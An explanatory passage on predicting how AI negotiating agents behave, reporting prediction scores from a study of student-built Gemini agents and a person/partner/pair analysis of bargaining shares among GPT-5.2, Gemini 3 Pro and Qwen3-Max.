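A forecaster could learn how an agent replies in each situation instead of measuring fixed demands or thresholds. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tried to predict an unfamiliar agent's next move from up to 16 of its earlier games. They trained their predictor on games between 13 leading language models and tested it on 91 agents built by students for a competition. These agents all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different prompts and control programs.

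The predictor combines the offers so far, the text of the conversation and the internal activations of a small language model that reads the game. The table compares it with a version that lacks the activations and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to make the prediction directly. Each predicted whether an agent would accept an offer, given 16 earlier games. The score is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more acceptable than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5.

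| Predictor | Dividing a sum | Haggling over a price |
|---|---|---|
| Full predictor, best version | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Without the activations | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.770 | 0.785 |

Seeing an agent's earlier games improved predictions a lot when the agents divided a sum. Without those games, the best score was 0.666. In one version of the full predictor, removing the marker that showed which games belonged to the agent being predicted lowered the score from 0.831 to 0.779. When agents haggled over a price, removing the marker lowered the score only from 0.826 to 0.817, so the agents' individual habits seem to have mattered less there.

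Shapira and colleagues also predicted the agents' next offers. When the agents divided $10,000, the typical error was $473 with the activations and $552 without them. An error of almost 5% of the total is small for many purposes, but it could easily put a predicted offer on the wrong side of an even split.

None of these scores measures how well the method predicts disagreement between a pair. To forecast that, one could build a predictor for each agent and simulate many negotiations between them. Each agent's moves could then depend on what the other had just done, which fixed thresholds and recorded offers don't allow.

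Small errors in the predicted chance of acceptance would build up over the rounds, however. Suppose there are six rounds and the responder has a 30% chance of accepting in each. The talks then fail 12% of the time. If the predictor puts the chance of acceptance at 35%, it forecasts failure only 8% of the time. The scores in the table wouldn't show this error, because they measure only whether the predictor ranks offers correctly. Multiplying every predicted chance of acceptance by the same number would leave the scores unchanged.

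### The person, the partner and the pair

When people negotiate with several partners, researchers can divide the variation in their results into separate effects:

result = overall average + person effect + partner effect + pair effect + chance

If the result is the share of the gains a person wins, the person effect is how much more that person wins than others do, whoever the partner is. The partner effect is how much more than usual the partner gives up to everyone. The pair effect is the part of the result specific to these two people, and only repeated negotiations between them can separate it from chance.

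A forecaster can estimate the first two effects from games with other people, but not the pair effect. A large pair effect limits how accurate such a forecast can be, however much data it uses. Suppose true disagreement rates vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If pair effects account for 40% of the variance, a forecast with perfect estimates of everything else would typically miss by 15 × √0.4, or about 9.5 points. If they account for 10%, it would miss by about 4.7 points.

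A forecast made from each agent's own demands already accounts for whether two agents' usual demands are compatible, so some of the pair effect on disagreement rates may not make it less accurate. The pair effect is a problem when agents change their demands, thresholds or concessions depending on their partner, because measuring each agent separately can't reveal those changes.

Liang and Xu argue that a model's bargaining strength depends on its counterpart. Their published results for the strongest model from each company can be used to estimate the pair effects. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains.

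| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Self-play is a poor guide to what Qwen will win from other models. As the buyer, Qwen took 91% of the gains from a copy of itself but only about 60% from GPT or Gemini. Its high share in self-play comes mostly from Qwen being a tough buyer and a very soft seller, rather than from an effect specific to the pair. When Gemini was the seller, Qwen won 7.3 points more as the buyer than Gemini did. When Gemini was the buyer, Qwen gave up 25.1 points more as the seller than Gemini did. Adding both differences to the buyer's 53.9% share in Gemini's self-play predicts 86.3% for Qwen's self-play, fairly close to the actual 91.4%.

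The same holds for the whole table, where fitting one effect for each buyer and one for each seller leaves only about 1% of the variation unexplained and every share is within 2.6 points of its fitted value. Nine unrelated numbers would leave about half of their variation unexplained on average, so the close fit isn't just a result of having few numbers. Measuring each of these three models separately as buyer and as seller would have predicted the division of the gains well. The data can't show whether pair effects matter for disagreement, because every game between different models ended in a deal.
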